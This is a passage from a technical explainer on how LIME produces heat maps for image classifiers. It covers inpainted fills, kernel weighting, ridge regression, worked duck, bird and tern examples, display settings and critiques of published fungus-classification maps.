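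The maps improved only slightly. Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around the strongest part of each map and compared it with the box marking the object. The boxes did not match for 28.05% of photographs with LIME and 26.55% with LIME-G. On the deletion test, where lower is better, LIME scored 0.136 and LIME-G scored 0.117. A third measure showed no clear difference.

Chaves suspects that the comparison favoured LIME-G, because filling SLIC's nearly square regions with flat grey makes an image look like a puzzle with missing pieces. Using quickshift regions, mean-colour fills and a different inpainting model, Chaves found no notable advantage for generated fills on 500 photographs, although the generated fills did handle all 12 of the difficult ones.

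Lindl and colleagues developed LILI (2026), which uses a newer inpainting model, LaMa, and can widen each hidden region by a few pixels so that no rim of the object remains. They compared it with LIME and their own version of LIME-G by using each method to explain Inception-v3's predictions on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Fill | Distance from real photographs | Saliency score | Agreement between runs | Seconds per photograph |
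|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | mean colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.74 | 0.72 | 8.7–9.2 |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 | −1.82 | 0.85 | 12.1–12.6 |

The distance column measures how much the features that the network computes for perturbed images differ from those it computes for real photographs, so a lower value means more realistic images. LILI did far better than the others, but DeepFill did worse than plain mean colour, so a generated fill is not always more realistic by this measure than a flat one.

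For the saliency score, Lindl and colleagues cropped each photograph to the regions the map ranked highest and ran the classifier on the crop. Lower values are better, and small crops with a high class score give lower values. The table shows the average over 100 photographs at each method's best widening. LILI's lead of 0.19 over LIME is equivalent to a 21% higher class score for crops of the same size. LILI did best with a widening of 3 pixels. With 8 pixels, its average was −1.69, worse than with no widening (−1.77).

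Repeated runs of LILI agreed with each other slightly less than repeated runs of LIME did. Lindl and colleagues suggest this is because a generated fill depends on which other regions are hidden, while a mean colour is always the same. Agarwal and Nguyen had found LIME-G more repeatable than LIME overall, though not on most bird photographs. Their version of LIME filled hidden regions with grey, which may explain the different result.

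LILI is fairly fast for a method that generates its fill. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* uses the larger model Stable Diffusion and cites a running time of five days on one graphics processor for 50,000 images. At that rate, the 1,000 images for a single LIME map would take about two and a half hours.

For a biologist looking for shortcuts, what the inpainting model draws is a more serious concern than how much computation it needs. If LIME hides half the regions of a snowy field, the model can draw more snow, guided by the visible half. The class score then barely changes, and the snow's coefficient is near zero for the same reason as with the mean-colour fill. More realistic snow preserves the shortcut better. None of LILI's tests measured whether it could reveal a background that a classifier was known to rely on.

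Generated content can also add new evidence for a class. When Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to redraw the backgrounds of bird photographs, it sometimes added feathers or beaks. The ecological study placed harbour seals on generated backgrounds, and its detector labelled some of the clouds and studio objects as seals. When the researchers tried to replace seals with boats, two replacements could look alike but produce no detection in one case and a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in the other.

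### Inspecting the perturbed images

Some of these problems are visible before LIME fits its surrogate. The user can submit one image with every region filled. If its class score is still high, the fill has left too much evidence in place. Plotting the 1,000 class scores against the number of hidden regions, as Rashid and colleagues do, also helps. If almost all the scores are near zero, the photograph probably needs fewer regions, and if almost all are high, it may need a different fill.

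For uniform backgrounds, the user can run LIME twice on the same regions, filling hidden regions with their mean colours in one run and a contrasting colour in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coefficient for the snow is 0.02 with mean colour and 0.30 with black. The first value doesn't show that the classifier ignores the snow, because filling snow with its mean colour barely changes it. The second may come from losing the snow or from adding black patches. If black patches of similar size on the trees lower the score just as much, the patches are the more likely cause. If the score falls only when the patches are on the snow, the classifier may well depend on the snow, and it is worth testing with real photographs of foxes on other ground.

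## Fitting the linear model that gives each region its weight

After the classifier scores the perturbed images, LIME has a table with one row per image. Each row holds a one for each visible region, a zero for each hidden region, and the class score. LIME fits the surrogate model to this table by weighted linear regression.

### How much each perturbed image counts

The Python package LIME uses the cosine distance by default to measure how far a perturbed image is from the original. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The original photograph corresponds to a list of ones, because all its regions are visible. For a copy with s of its d regions hidden, the distance is:

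D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

A function called the kernel turns this distance into a weight:

π = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

The kernel width, ν, is 0.25 by default. A smaller width makes the weight fall faster as the distance grows. For a photograph with 60 regions, the default gives these weights:

| Hidden regions | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.50 |
| 35 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.06 |

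Nearly all the images LIME produces have between 22 and 38 hidden regions, and their weights fall from 0.72 to 0.29 across that range. An image with 10 hidden regions would have almost twice the weight of one with 30, but LIME almost never produces an image with so few. The average number of hidden regions is therefore about 29 with the weights and 30 without them. At the default settings, "local" in LIME's name refers to photographs with about half their regions hidden.

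### The regression

LIME chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ to β_d that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ_i π_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ Σ_j β_j²

Here y_i is the class score of perturbed image i, π_i is its weight, and z_ij is 1 if region j is visible in it and 0 if not. The first part adds up the surrogate's weighted squared errors. An error on an image with 25 hidden regions counts about 1.75 times as much as the same error on one with 35. The second part penalizes large coefficients, which makes this a ridge regression. The penalty keeps the coefficients from becoming extreme when the images contain too little information to separate the effects of two regions.

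The package sets the penalty strength λ to 1, which has little effect with 1,000 images. The images' weights add up to about 500, so the penalty shrinks each coefficient by a little under 1%. *What does LIME really see in images?*, by Garreau and Mardaoui, therefore leaves the penalty out of its mathematical analysis.

Besides the coefficients, the package returns the intercept, R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original photograph. R² is the weighted share of the variation in the class scores that the surrogate reproduces. All three are useful for spotting a poor fit.

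### Differences from the 2016 paper

The common software differs from the original description in some respects. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested the L2 (ordinary straight-line) distance for images and the cosine distance for text. They also gave every number of visible regions an equal chance, which produced many more images close to the original than showing or hiding each region independently with equal probability, as LIME does now. The stratified sampling that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024 resembles this earlier scheme.

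The package also uses a different regression from the original paper. Ribeiro and colleagues used a procedure they called K-Lasso. It selects K regions (10 in their image example) using lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, then fits an ordinary least-squares regression to those regions alone. The package instead fits a ridge regression and allows up to 100,000 regions in the explanation, so in practice it keeps them all.

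Selecting ten regions makes a map easier to read, but it can hide an effect spread across many regions. If 30 small patches of reeds each add 0.01 to the score for "bittern", together they add 0.30, yet none of them may make the top ten. A user checking whether the network relies on the background should therefore keep all the coefficients, even if the published figure shows only a few.

Defaults differ between packages. Xplique, for example, uses the Euclidean (L2) distance with a kernel width of 45, a ridge penalty of 2 and only 150 perturbed images. With so few images, that penalty shrinks the coefficients by roughly 5% or more.

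The effect of the kernel width depends on the distance measure used with it. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) kept the width of 0.25 but switched the package to the L2 distance between the lists of ones and zeros. In its formula, hiding a single region reduces an image's weight to about 10⁻⁷, and hiding 10 of 20 regions reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. The fitting errors then have almost no weight, so the penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

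Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs using a ResNet-18, with 2,048 perturbed versions of each. R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. They present the result as a defect of LIME's default settings, but it does not apply to the package's default cosine distance, which gives typical perturbed images weights near 0.5. Anyone publishing LIME maps should report both the distance and the width.

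Tan and colleagues propose showing each region with a probability above one half, which generates images closer to the original, instead of relying on weights. They prove that, for their kernel, this gives the same coefficients as weighting would if LIME had unlimited images. For example, a kernel width of about 0.67 is equivalent to showing each region 90% of the time, which would hide six of 60 regions on average.

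### A worked example

An invented example with three regions shows what the regression does when regions work together. A photograph of a duck contains its head (H), its body (B) and the water (W). Each letter is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The classifier's score for the species is:

score = 0.05 + 0.50W + 0.40HB

The water adds 0.50 on its own. The duck adds 0.40, but only if both head and body are visible, because the product HB is zero otherwise. The table compares the scores of the eight possible images with those from the best linear surrogate when all eight count equally and there is no penalty.

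| Head | Body | Water | Classifier | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, each coefficient is the average score with the region visible minus the average with it hidden. For the water, this is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50. For the head, it is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, and the body has the same value. The intercept makes the surrogate's average equal the classifier's average of 0.40. Each region is visible half the time, so the intercept is 0.40 − ½ × (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20) = −0.05. The surrogate is therefore:

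−0.05 + 0.50W + 0.20H + 0.20B

The surrogate gives 0.85 for the whole photograph, while the classifier gives 0.95. They differ because the head and body interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is visible. Showing the head adds 0.40 to the classifier's output if the body is visible and nothing if the body is hidden. The surrogate can give the head only one weight, so it uses the average, 0.20. Its output is therefore too low when both parts are visible and too high when only one is.

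R² is 0.89 in this example, because the scores have a variance of 0.0925 and the surrogate's errors, which are all 0.10 in size, account for 0.01 of it. A surrogate that fits well overall can still be inaccurate for a single region. Hiding the duck's head in the original photograph lowers the score by 0.40, from 0.95 to 0.55, but the head's coefficient is only 0.20.

This limits the common practice of subtracting coefficients from a probability to predict the effect of removing features. The introductory article in the LIME repository does this for a text classifier that gives a post a probability of 0.57 for atheism. Two words in the post have weights of 0.14 and 0.12, and removing both brings the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The subtraction works if the words act independently. For the duck, it correctly predicts 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 when the head and body are both hidden,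 but it predicts 0.75 when only the head is hidden, and the actual probability is 0.55.

The kernel also affects the result. With only three regions, the package's default weights are far from equal: 1 for the complete photograph, 0.76 with one region hidden, 0.24 with two hidden and almost nothing with all three hidden. Repeating the regression with these weights, again without the penalty, raises the coefficients of the head and body to 0.31 each and leaves the water's at 0.50. The duck's total rises from 0.40 with equal weights to 0.62, more than the water's, although the classifier and photograph are the same. With 60 regions, typical images have more similar weights, and the coefficients of the head and body would stay close to 0.20.

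### What the coefficients converge to

LIME draws its perturbed images at random, so two runs give slightly different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values, which they call the limit explanation, as the number of images grows, although their proof requires far more images than is practical. The limit depends on the classifier, the photograph, the regions, the fill and the kernel. More images therefore reduce the random error but don't correct a distortion in the limit. With equal weights, for example, the coefficient for the duck's head would still settle at 0.20 however many images LIME used.

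Garreau and Mardaoui also derived a formula for the limit:

β_j = (1/c) × (a₁ E[πf] + a₂ E[πz_j f] + a₃ Σ_{k≠j} E[πz_k f])

Here f is the class score, π is the image's weight, and E is the average over all possible perturbed images. The constants c, a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend only on the number of regions and the kernel width. As the width grows, all the image weights approach 1, and the constants approach ¼, −½, 1 and 0. The last term then disappears, and the region's weight becomes twice the difference between the average score with the region visible and the overall average. This is the simplified formula that explained why snow can vanish from a map. For the water in the duck example, it gives 2 × (0.65 − 0.40) = 0.50, the same value the regression gave.

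The limit is also linear in the classifier, so if a class score is the sum of two parts, its coefficients are the sums of the parts' coefficients. For instance, the map for an average of two classifiers is the average of their maps, provided that the regions, fill and kernel are the same. If a user adds the probabilities of red fox and Arctic fox to get a score for "fox", the coefficients for "fox" are the sums of the two species' coefficients.

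Species probabilities add up to one whichever regions are visible, so each region's coefficients over all the classifier's species must add up to zero. If a patch of snow has a coefficient of 0.30 for Arctic fox, its coefficients for the other species must total −0.30. It may be worth checking which species have the negative coefficients, because if most of the −0.30 belongs to red fox, the snow mainly helps the classifier choose between the two foxes.

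If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the formula from the fox in the snow example, which multiplies pixel weights by differences from the fill, holds at any kernel width. Garreau and Mardaoui found that the surrogate then predicts the score of the original photograph exactly. They confirmed the formula by running LIME five times on a handwritten digit with a black fill. One region had large pixel weights but contained only black pixels, so its coefficient was zero, as predicted.

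Even for such a simple classifier, a nonzero coefficient doesn't show that the region itself helps to identify the species. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give weight to suppressor variables, which don't predict the label themselves but help the classifier correct for noise in features that do. For example, a classifier might compare a bird's brightness with that of the sky to allow for poor light. The sky would then get a nonzero coefficient even if it looked the same behind every species. The map would faithfully show that the classifier uses the sky, but the classifier wouldn't be using it as a shortcut for identifying the species.

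### When a feature covers several regions

Interactions have a larger effect when a feature covers more than two regions. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that scores a greyscale image 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. With a black fill, hiding any part of the shape reduces the score to 0. If the whole shape lies in one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0, as they should.

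If the shape covers p regions, each of them gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel, because showing one helps only if the other p − 1 are also visible. The chance of that is 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui's predictions matched LIME's coefficients in their experiments on handwritten digits, which used 1,000 perturbed images and the default penalty. The coefficients don't depend on how much of the shape each region contains. If even a few pixels spill over into a second region, the first region's coefficient falls by half.

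The total also falls once the shape covers more than two regions. The last column of this table gives the corresponding Shapley values, which come from another method.

| Regions covered | LIME, each region | LIME, total | Shapley value, each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
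| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

This can distort the comparison between an animal and its background. Suppose, in another invented example, that a bird covers six regions and the snow behind it forms one. The classifier's score is 0.05, plus 0.60 if the whole bird is visible, plus 0.30 if the snow is visible, so the bird adds twice as much as the snow. With equal weights, however, each part of the bird gets a coefficient of 0.60/32, or about 0.02, while the snow gets 0.30 if the fill contrasts with it. The bird's six coefficients add up to only 0.11, so a biologist would conclude from this map that the classifier relies mainly on snow.

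The surrogate predicts a score of 0.42 for the original photograph, while the classifier's score is 0.95. The surrogate's R² of 0.82 would not reveal this error. All six parts of the bird are visible in only one of 64 perturbed images, so a poor fit to the complete bird has little effect on R².

Redundancy has the same effect on the coefficients. Suppose instead that the classifier adds the 0.60 if at least one of the bird's six regions is visible. Each region then changes the score only when the other five are hidden, which again happens one time in 32, so the coefficients and R² are the same as before. This time the surrogate's prediction for the original photograph is close to the classifier's score, at 1.00 against 0.95. The error shows in the intercept, which estimates the score with every region hidden as 0.58, when the classifier's actual score for that image is 0.05.

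Real networks rarely follow such strict rules, but these cases suggest two checks that need little extra computation. The user can compare the surrogate's prediction for the original photograph with the classifier's score for that photograph. The user can also compare the surrogate's intercept with the classifier's score when every region is filled. If either pair differs widely, the user cannot simply add up the coefficients to estimate the effect of hiding the whole animal.

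Running LIME again with the whole bird as one region avoids the splitting. In both versions of the example, the bird then gets 0.60 and the snow 0.30. This map cannot show which part of the bird matters, so it complements the finer map. Dividing the snow into six regions as well would not reliably solve the problem. If each patch of snow added 0.05 independently, the snow's total would still be 0.30 and the bird's 0.11.

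### Other kernels and surrogates

Making the perturbed images more similar to the original would completely change the map of the bird. If LIME showed each region 90% of the time, as Tan and colleagues' approach allows, and the classifier recognized the bird only when all six parts were visible, each part would get a coefficient of 0.60 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.35. Every part would then rank above the snow. The six coefficients would add up to 2.1, although an effect on a probability can't exceed 1. If any one part were enough for the classifier to recognize the bird, the coefficients would be practically zero, because the other five parts would almost never be hidden together.

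The more local the fit, the closer each coefficient is to the effect of hiding one region while nearly everything else stays visible. This effect is reasonable to measure, but it isn't the bird's share of the prediction, and it can fail to show the importance of a bird that the classifier would recognise from any one of its parts.

KernelSHAP, a related attribution method, uses the same kind of regression with a different kernel and no penalty. Its weight for an image with v of its d regions visible is:

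(d − 1) / (C(d, v) × v × (d − v))

where C(d, v) is the number of ways to choose v regions out of d. The weight is infinite when all or none of the regions are visible, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier on the original photograph and on the fully filled one. The coefficients are then Shapley values, a way of dividing a total among contributors that comes from game theory. They always add up to the difference between those two scores. The six parts of the bird would get 0.10 each, for a total of 0.60, whether the classifier needed all of them or just one.

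*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that different kernels produce different attributions and that LIME's kernel does not satisfy the rules that define Shapley values. KernelSHAP's fixed total is a clear advantage for comparing an animal with its background when they have different numbers of regions, although that total still depends on the fill.

Another option is to replace the linear surrogate with a tree-based model, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) does. Trees can represent rules such as "head and body both visible". The paper notes that a surrogate has to be simple enough to understand but flexible enough to follow the classifier, and it lists the kernel width and the distance among the settings that are difficult to tune. A tree has no single coefficient for each region, so it doesn't translate as directly into a heat map.

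Some versions of LIME adjust the kernel automatically, but *Which LIME should I trust?* lists the ones it describes under methods for tabular data rather than images. For photographs, users still largely have to choose the kernel themselves.

### Comparison with integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui's result for weighted sums also links LIME to integrated gradients. If a neural network's score changes smoothly, a weighted sum of pixels may approximate it between the filled image and the original photograph. Garreau and Mardaoui found the pixel weights for this approximation by changing one image into the other in 20 steps and averaging the gradient, which measures how strongly the class score responds to each pixel. The gradient at the original photograph alone can be close to zero when the network is very confident, even for pixels that matter.

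Putting these average gradients into the formula for weighted sums gives an estimate of LIME's coefficients. Each region's estimate is the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, with the filled image as the baseline.

Garreau and Mardaoui compared this estimate with LIME's actual coefficients on 1,000 photographs from an ImageNet competition. For each photograph, they took the five regions with the largest positive coefficients according to each method and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, then did the same with the top ten.

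| Network | Overlap of top five | Overlap of top ten |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Expected by chance | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Two lists of five that share three regions have an overlap of 0.43, so the methods typically agreed on two or three of the top five. When they chose different regions, these were often close together. Agreement was much higher for four small networks trained on 32-by-32-pixel pictures, at 0.99 for one with a single hidden layer and 0.71 for the deepest, which had 12 layers.

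The overlap is far above chance, so another method can also find some of what LIME picks out in the regions it weights most highly. For these networks, a simple linear approximation accounts for only part of the LIME map, and it worked least well for InceptionV3, the largest of the three. The coefficients also differed considerably, even where the two methods selected the same regions. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the link does not hold for classifiers whose scores change in jumps, such as random forests, because their gradients are zero everywhere.

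The comparison does not test whether either method is faithful, and Garreau and Mardaoui did not evaluate their estimate as an explanation in its own right. The two sets of results are also not fully independent, because both methods used the same regions and the same fill. Both would therefore miss snow that is nearly the same colour as its fill.

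## Reading the heat map of a species prediction

The regression gives each region a coefficient, and a display function draws the coefficients over the photograph. Most display functions omit some coefficients, and their settings can determine whether a reader concludes that the classifier relied on the bird or on the snow behind it.

### How display settings change the impression

By default, the Python package LIME marks up to five regions, all with positive coefficients. It marks a region with a coefficient of 0.40 the same way as one with a coefficient of 0.004. Even if every coefficient is close to zero, it still marks five regions, as long as at least five are positive.

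The R version uses a threshold instead. According to R Documentation's *Display image explanations as superpixel areas*, the default is 0.02, and the function leaves out negative coefficients unless the user asks for them.

These defaults would give opposite impressions of the invented example in which the bird covered six regions and the snow behind it was a seventh. The snow had a coefficient of 0.30, and each part of the bird had only about 0.019. With these coefficients, the R version would show only the snow. The Python package would mark the snow and four parts of the bird in the same way, so most of the marked regions would be on the bird. A colour scale would show the snow as dark and the bird as almost colourless.

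The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on how finely the user has divided the photograph. With 200 regions, the coefficients for the hyena photograph were tiny and almost equal. A threshold might leave such a map blank, while a display of the top five regions would look as definite as any other.

Maps that show only positive regions omit evidence against the species. A region can have a negative coefficient because it contains evidence for another species, or because the fill used to hide it resembles the species in question.

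Showing both positive and negative regions can leave out some of the positive ones, because the Python package then picks the five coefficients with the largest absolute values. Suppose the positive coefficients are 0.30 for a bird's body, 0.20 for its head, 0.12 for the water, 0.10 for its tail and 0.08 for its wing, while three patches of reeds have coefficients of −0.25, −0.22 and −0.21. The positive-only map includes the water, but the map with both signs shows only the body, the head and the three patches of reeds.

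When set to show both signs, the package colours positive regions green and negative ones red. VisuaLIME, written partly to replace this display, calls the colouring "somewhat misleading" because its strength depends on the photograph's brightness and not on the coefficient. The package's code raises the green value of every pixel in a positive region to the highest value in the picture, so a black crow turns bright green. White snow already has the highest value in all three colours, so it stays white even if the fill was suitable and its coefficient is large. Only an outline would show that LIME had selected it.

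Maps that colour regions by coefficient often use a separate scale for each photograph. The strongest region then gets the darkest colour whether its coefficient is 0.60 or 0.03, and a biologist comparing two such maps could think that the classifier relied equally on both regions. LIME's own displays for text shade each word relative to the largest weight in that text, but the bar chart beside the text has a scale that runs to at least 1, so readers can compare its bars across texts.

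The meaning of the colours varies too. Red marks evidence against the class in the Python and R versions. In *Interpreting a leaf identification model with LIME*, a tutorial for the Python library DIANNA, red marks the important regions and blue the less important ones. The tutorial explains a network's score for a red maple leaf. Its first map, with the default ten regions, consists of a few large, uninformative blocks, so the tutorial runs LIME again with 30 regions.

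The safest heat map for checking whether a classifier relies on the background shows every coefficient, positive and negative, on a scale that is centred on zero and the same for all the photographs being compared. The user can draw this map from the coefficients, which the Python package stores and DIANNA can return instead of simplified masks. A picture of the top five regions is still useful as an illustration beside it.

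### What to report with a map

Readers can't interpret a map without knowing how its maker produced it. An adequate caption for an invented example might be:

"The network gave this photograph a score of 0.91 for red fox. SLIC divided the photograph into 100 regions, and LIME fitted its surrogate to 1,000 perturbed images in which some regions were filled with black. The surrogate has an R² of 0.74 and predicts a score of 0.88 for the whole photograph. The heat map shows all coefficients on a scale from −0.3 to 0.3."

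The class score matters because LIME can draw an equally vivid map for a species that the classifier considers unlikely. R² and the surrogate's prediction help readers judge whether the coefficients describe the classifier. The R version prints the class, its probability and R² above each map, as the source code of *Display image explanations as superpixel areas* shows. The Python package calculates R² but does not draw it on the map, so users must add it themselves.

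The best source for a map's settings is the code that produced it. DIANNA's tutorial describes two changes for its second run, more regions and a white fill. The code sets the number of regions and the number of perturbed images, but not the fill. Anyone who relied on the description would misreport how LIME hid the regions.

### One map for each species

A map explains the score of one class. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with a photograph to which Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". They made a separate map for each class, showing up to ten regions that raised its score. The guitar was acoustic, so the top answer was wrong. The map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, and they attributed the mistake to it. In their view, such a map can increase trust in a network even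 when its answer is wrong, because it shows that the mistake is reasonable.

Acoustic guitars also have fretboards, so the highlighted fretboard helps to explain why the network predicted a guitar, but not why it ranked electric above acoustic. Similar species pose the same problem. A map for "common tern" may highlight the black cap, which Arctic terns share, without showing why the classifier predicted one species rather than the other.

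### Explaining the choice between two similar species

To find out why a classifier preferred one species to another, the user can explain the difference between their scores. This works best with the raw scores that go into the softmax function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each visible region adds a fixed amount to the raw scores of two terns and that hidden regions add nothing. LIME's coefficients then equal these amounts, apart from the slight shrinkage caused by the penalty:

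| Region | Common tern | Arctic tern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Back | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bill | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Water | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Total | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

The cap is the strongest region in the common tern's map, but neither it nor the back contributes to the difference between the two species' maps. The common tern scores higher because of the bill. Without it, the difference would be −0.5 and the Arctic tern would score higher. The water has a positive coefficient in the common tern's map but a larger one in the Arctic tern's, so it shifts the difference towards the Arctic tern.

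Users don't need access to the raw scores if the classifier uses softmax, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the raw scores:

ln(p_a / p_b) = s_a − s_b

The user can give LIME this number for each perturbed image, or run LIME separately on the logarithm of each probability and subtract one set of coefficients from the other. Both methods give the same result if the two sets come from the same perturbed images and include every region.

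Subtracting the probabilities doesn't completely remove the effect of shared features. Suppose that the common tern has a probability of 0.60 and the Arctic tern 0.35, and that hiding the cap halves both because other birds become more likely. The difference falls from 0.25 to 0.125, so the cap still seems to matter to the choice between the terns. The ratio stays at 1.71, which shows that the cap favours neither.

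The ratio does not reflect how likely either species is. Probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 have the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.3, so perturbed images in which the bird is unrecognisable influence the fit as much as those in which it is clear. It therefore makes sense to use the difference map together with the two ordinary maps.

A map that explains a species' probability in part contrasts that species with the others, because the probability also depends on the other species' scores. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes this point about gradient-based methods, where explaining a softmax probability yields a weighted contrast with the other classes and explaining a raw score does not. The same applies to LIME, since the contrast comes from the number being explained. Two LIME maps may therefore differ because one explains a probability and the other a raw score.

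Shared features also partly cancel in real networks. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, studied how a ResNet-50 distinguishes beagles from English foxhounds, two breeds it often confuses. They described the network's internal features as ten recurring visual patterns and used integrated gradients, rather than LIME, to divide the difference between the two breeds' raw scores among the patterns. Several patterns that strongly raised the beagle score also raised the foxhound score. One pattern favoured the foxhound even though it came from beagle pictures. More of the patterns clearly favoured the beagle when the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

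To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two top-ranked patterns for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the difference between the two classes' scores more than removing random patterns did. The rankings' advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for patterns that favoured the rival class. The researchers advise caution about the exact attribution sizes, because the ten patterns reproduce the network's features only approximately.

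### A high coefficient does not make a region necessary

Suppose a classifier gives "mallard" a score of 0.95 if the bird or the water is visible, and 0.05 if LIME hides both. If LIME weights the four possible images equally and applies no penalty, the average score is 0.95 with the bird visible and (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.50 with it hidden. The bird's coefficient is therefore 0.45, as is the water's, even though hiding only one of them leaves the score at 0.95.

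As with the duck's head, the coefficient is an average, here of an effect of 0.90 with the water hidden and none with it visible. Two other classifiers would produce exactly the same coefficients, one that adds 0.45 for each visible region and one that needs both:

| | Either is enough | Each adds 0.45 | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of bird | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coefficient of water | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
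| Score, whole photograph | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Score, only bird hidden | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Score, only water hidden | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Score, both hidden | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| R² | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Surrogate's prediction, whole photograph | 1.18 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The heat maps would be identical. R² distinguishes the second classifier from the other two but doesn't separate those two from each other, which the surrogate's prediction for the whole photograph does. Both values are harder to interpret in real photographs with dozens of regions, so it is simpler to submit two more images, one with only the bird hidden and one with only the water hidden.

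Both images, one with the water hidden and one with the bird hidden, are necessary. A biologist who hid only the water would see the score stay at 0.95 and might conclude that the classifier didn't use the water. Hiding only the bird would also leave the score at 0.95, which suggests that the classifier might report a mallard on an empty pond.

Averaging has an advantage over hiding one region at a time, which would give both the bird and the water an effect of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a procedure that removes one word at a time from book and DVD reviews, using simple classifiers whose important words they already knew. For decision trees, LIME found over 90% of these words. The other procedure found far fewer, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. LIME is therefore better at detecting evidence that can be removed without changing the prediction,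 but its coefficients don't show whether removing that evidence would change it.

### A region is a place, not a property

LIME hides everything in a region at once, so if the orange breast of a European robin has a large coefficient, the classifier may be using its colour, the texture of its feathers or the shape of its edge. Three classifiers that each used one of these could produce the same map. The map is evidence that the patch matters, but not that the classifier recognises the orange breast.

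RDocumentation's introduction to the R version of LIME shows a map for a photograph of fruit and vegetables and explains the network's implausible second choice by saying that the network picked up "waxy areas" of the produce. The map shows only where those areas are. Waxiness is a reasonable guess, but their colour or rounded outline could have had the same effect. An experiment that changed only one property would be more informative, for example by removing the colour from the areas while keeping their shape and shading.

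Some properties, such as the sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, are spread across the whole image. Filling a region with its own mean colour preserves the tint, so all the coefficients for "retro" would be near zero. A grey fill removes a little of the tint each time, which would probably produce small positive coefficients across the whole image. A top-five display would then mark five regions no more important than the rest. The colour cast of an infrared flash or the sharpness of a particular camera could mislead a reader in the same way.

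### Three published readings

Interpretations of published maps of fungi and plants can go well beyond what the coefficients show. In *Explainable deep learning techniques for microscopic fungi classification*, Hossain, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on 9,114 small pictures cut from microscope images of five kinds of fungus. It classified 95.39% of the validation pictures correctly. They published one LIME map for each of four kinds, and concluded that LIME and two versions of Grad-CAM had validated the network's focus on biologically significant structures.

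The maps are weak evidence for this conclusion. Hossain and colleagues did not hide or change the structures to see how the predictions responded, and they acknowledge that their study of explanations was mainly qualitative and needs checking by mycologists. Their descriptions of the maps also conflict. For *Aspergillus niger*, they describe Grad-CAM's highlights as strong and concentrated but LIME's as broadly dispersed. The maps may come from different images, but if both patterns count as confirmation, it is hard to see what pattern would have counted against the network.

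Checking the maps against known anatomy is also difficult because the labels are inconsistent. Hossain and colleagues identify class H3 as *Trichophyton rubrum* when they describe the data and as *Epidermophyton floccosum* in the caption to the LIME maps. The names for H5 and H6 change too. In addition, many of the small pictures came from the same microscope image. If some of these were in the training set and others in the validation set, the network could have used the lighting or staining of the original image. The maps could not have ruled this out because lighting and staining, like the sepia tint, are not confined to a particular region.

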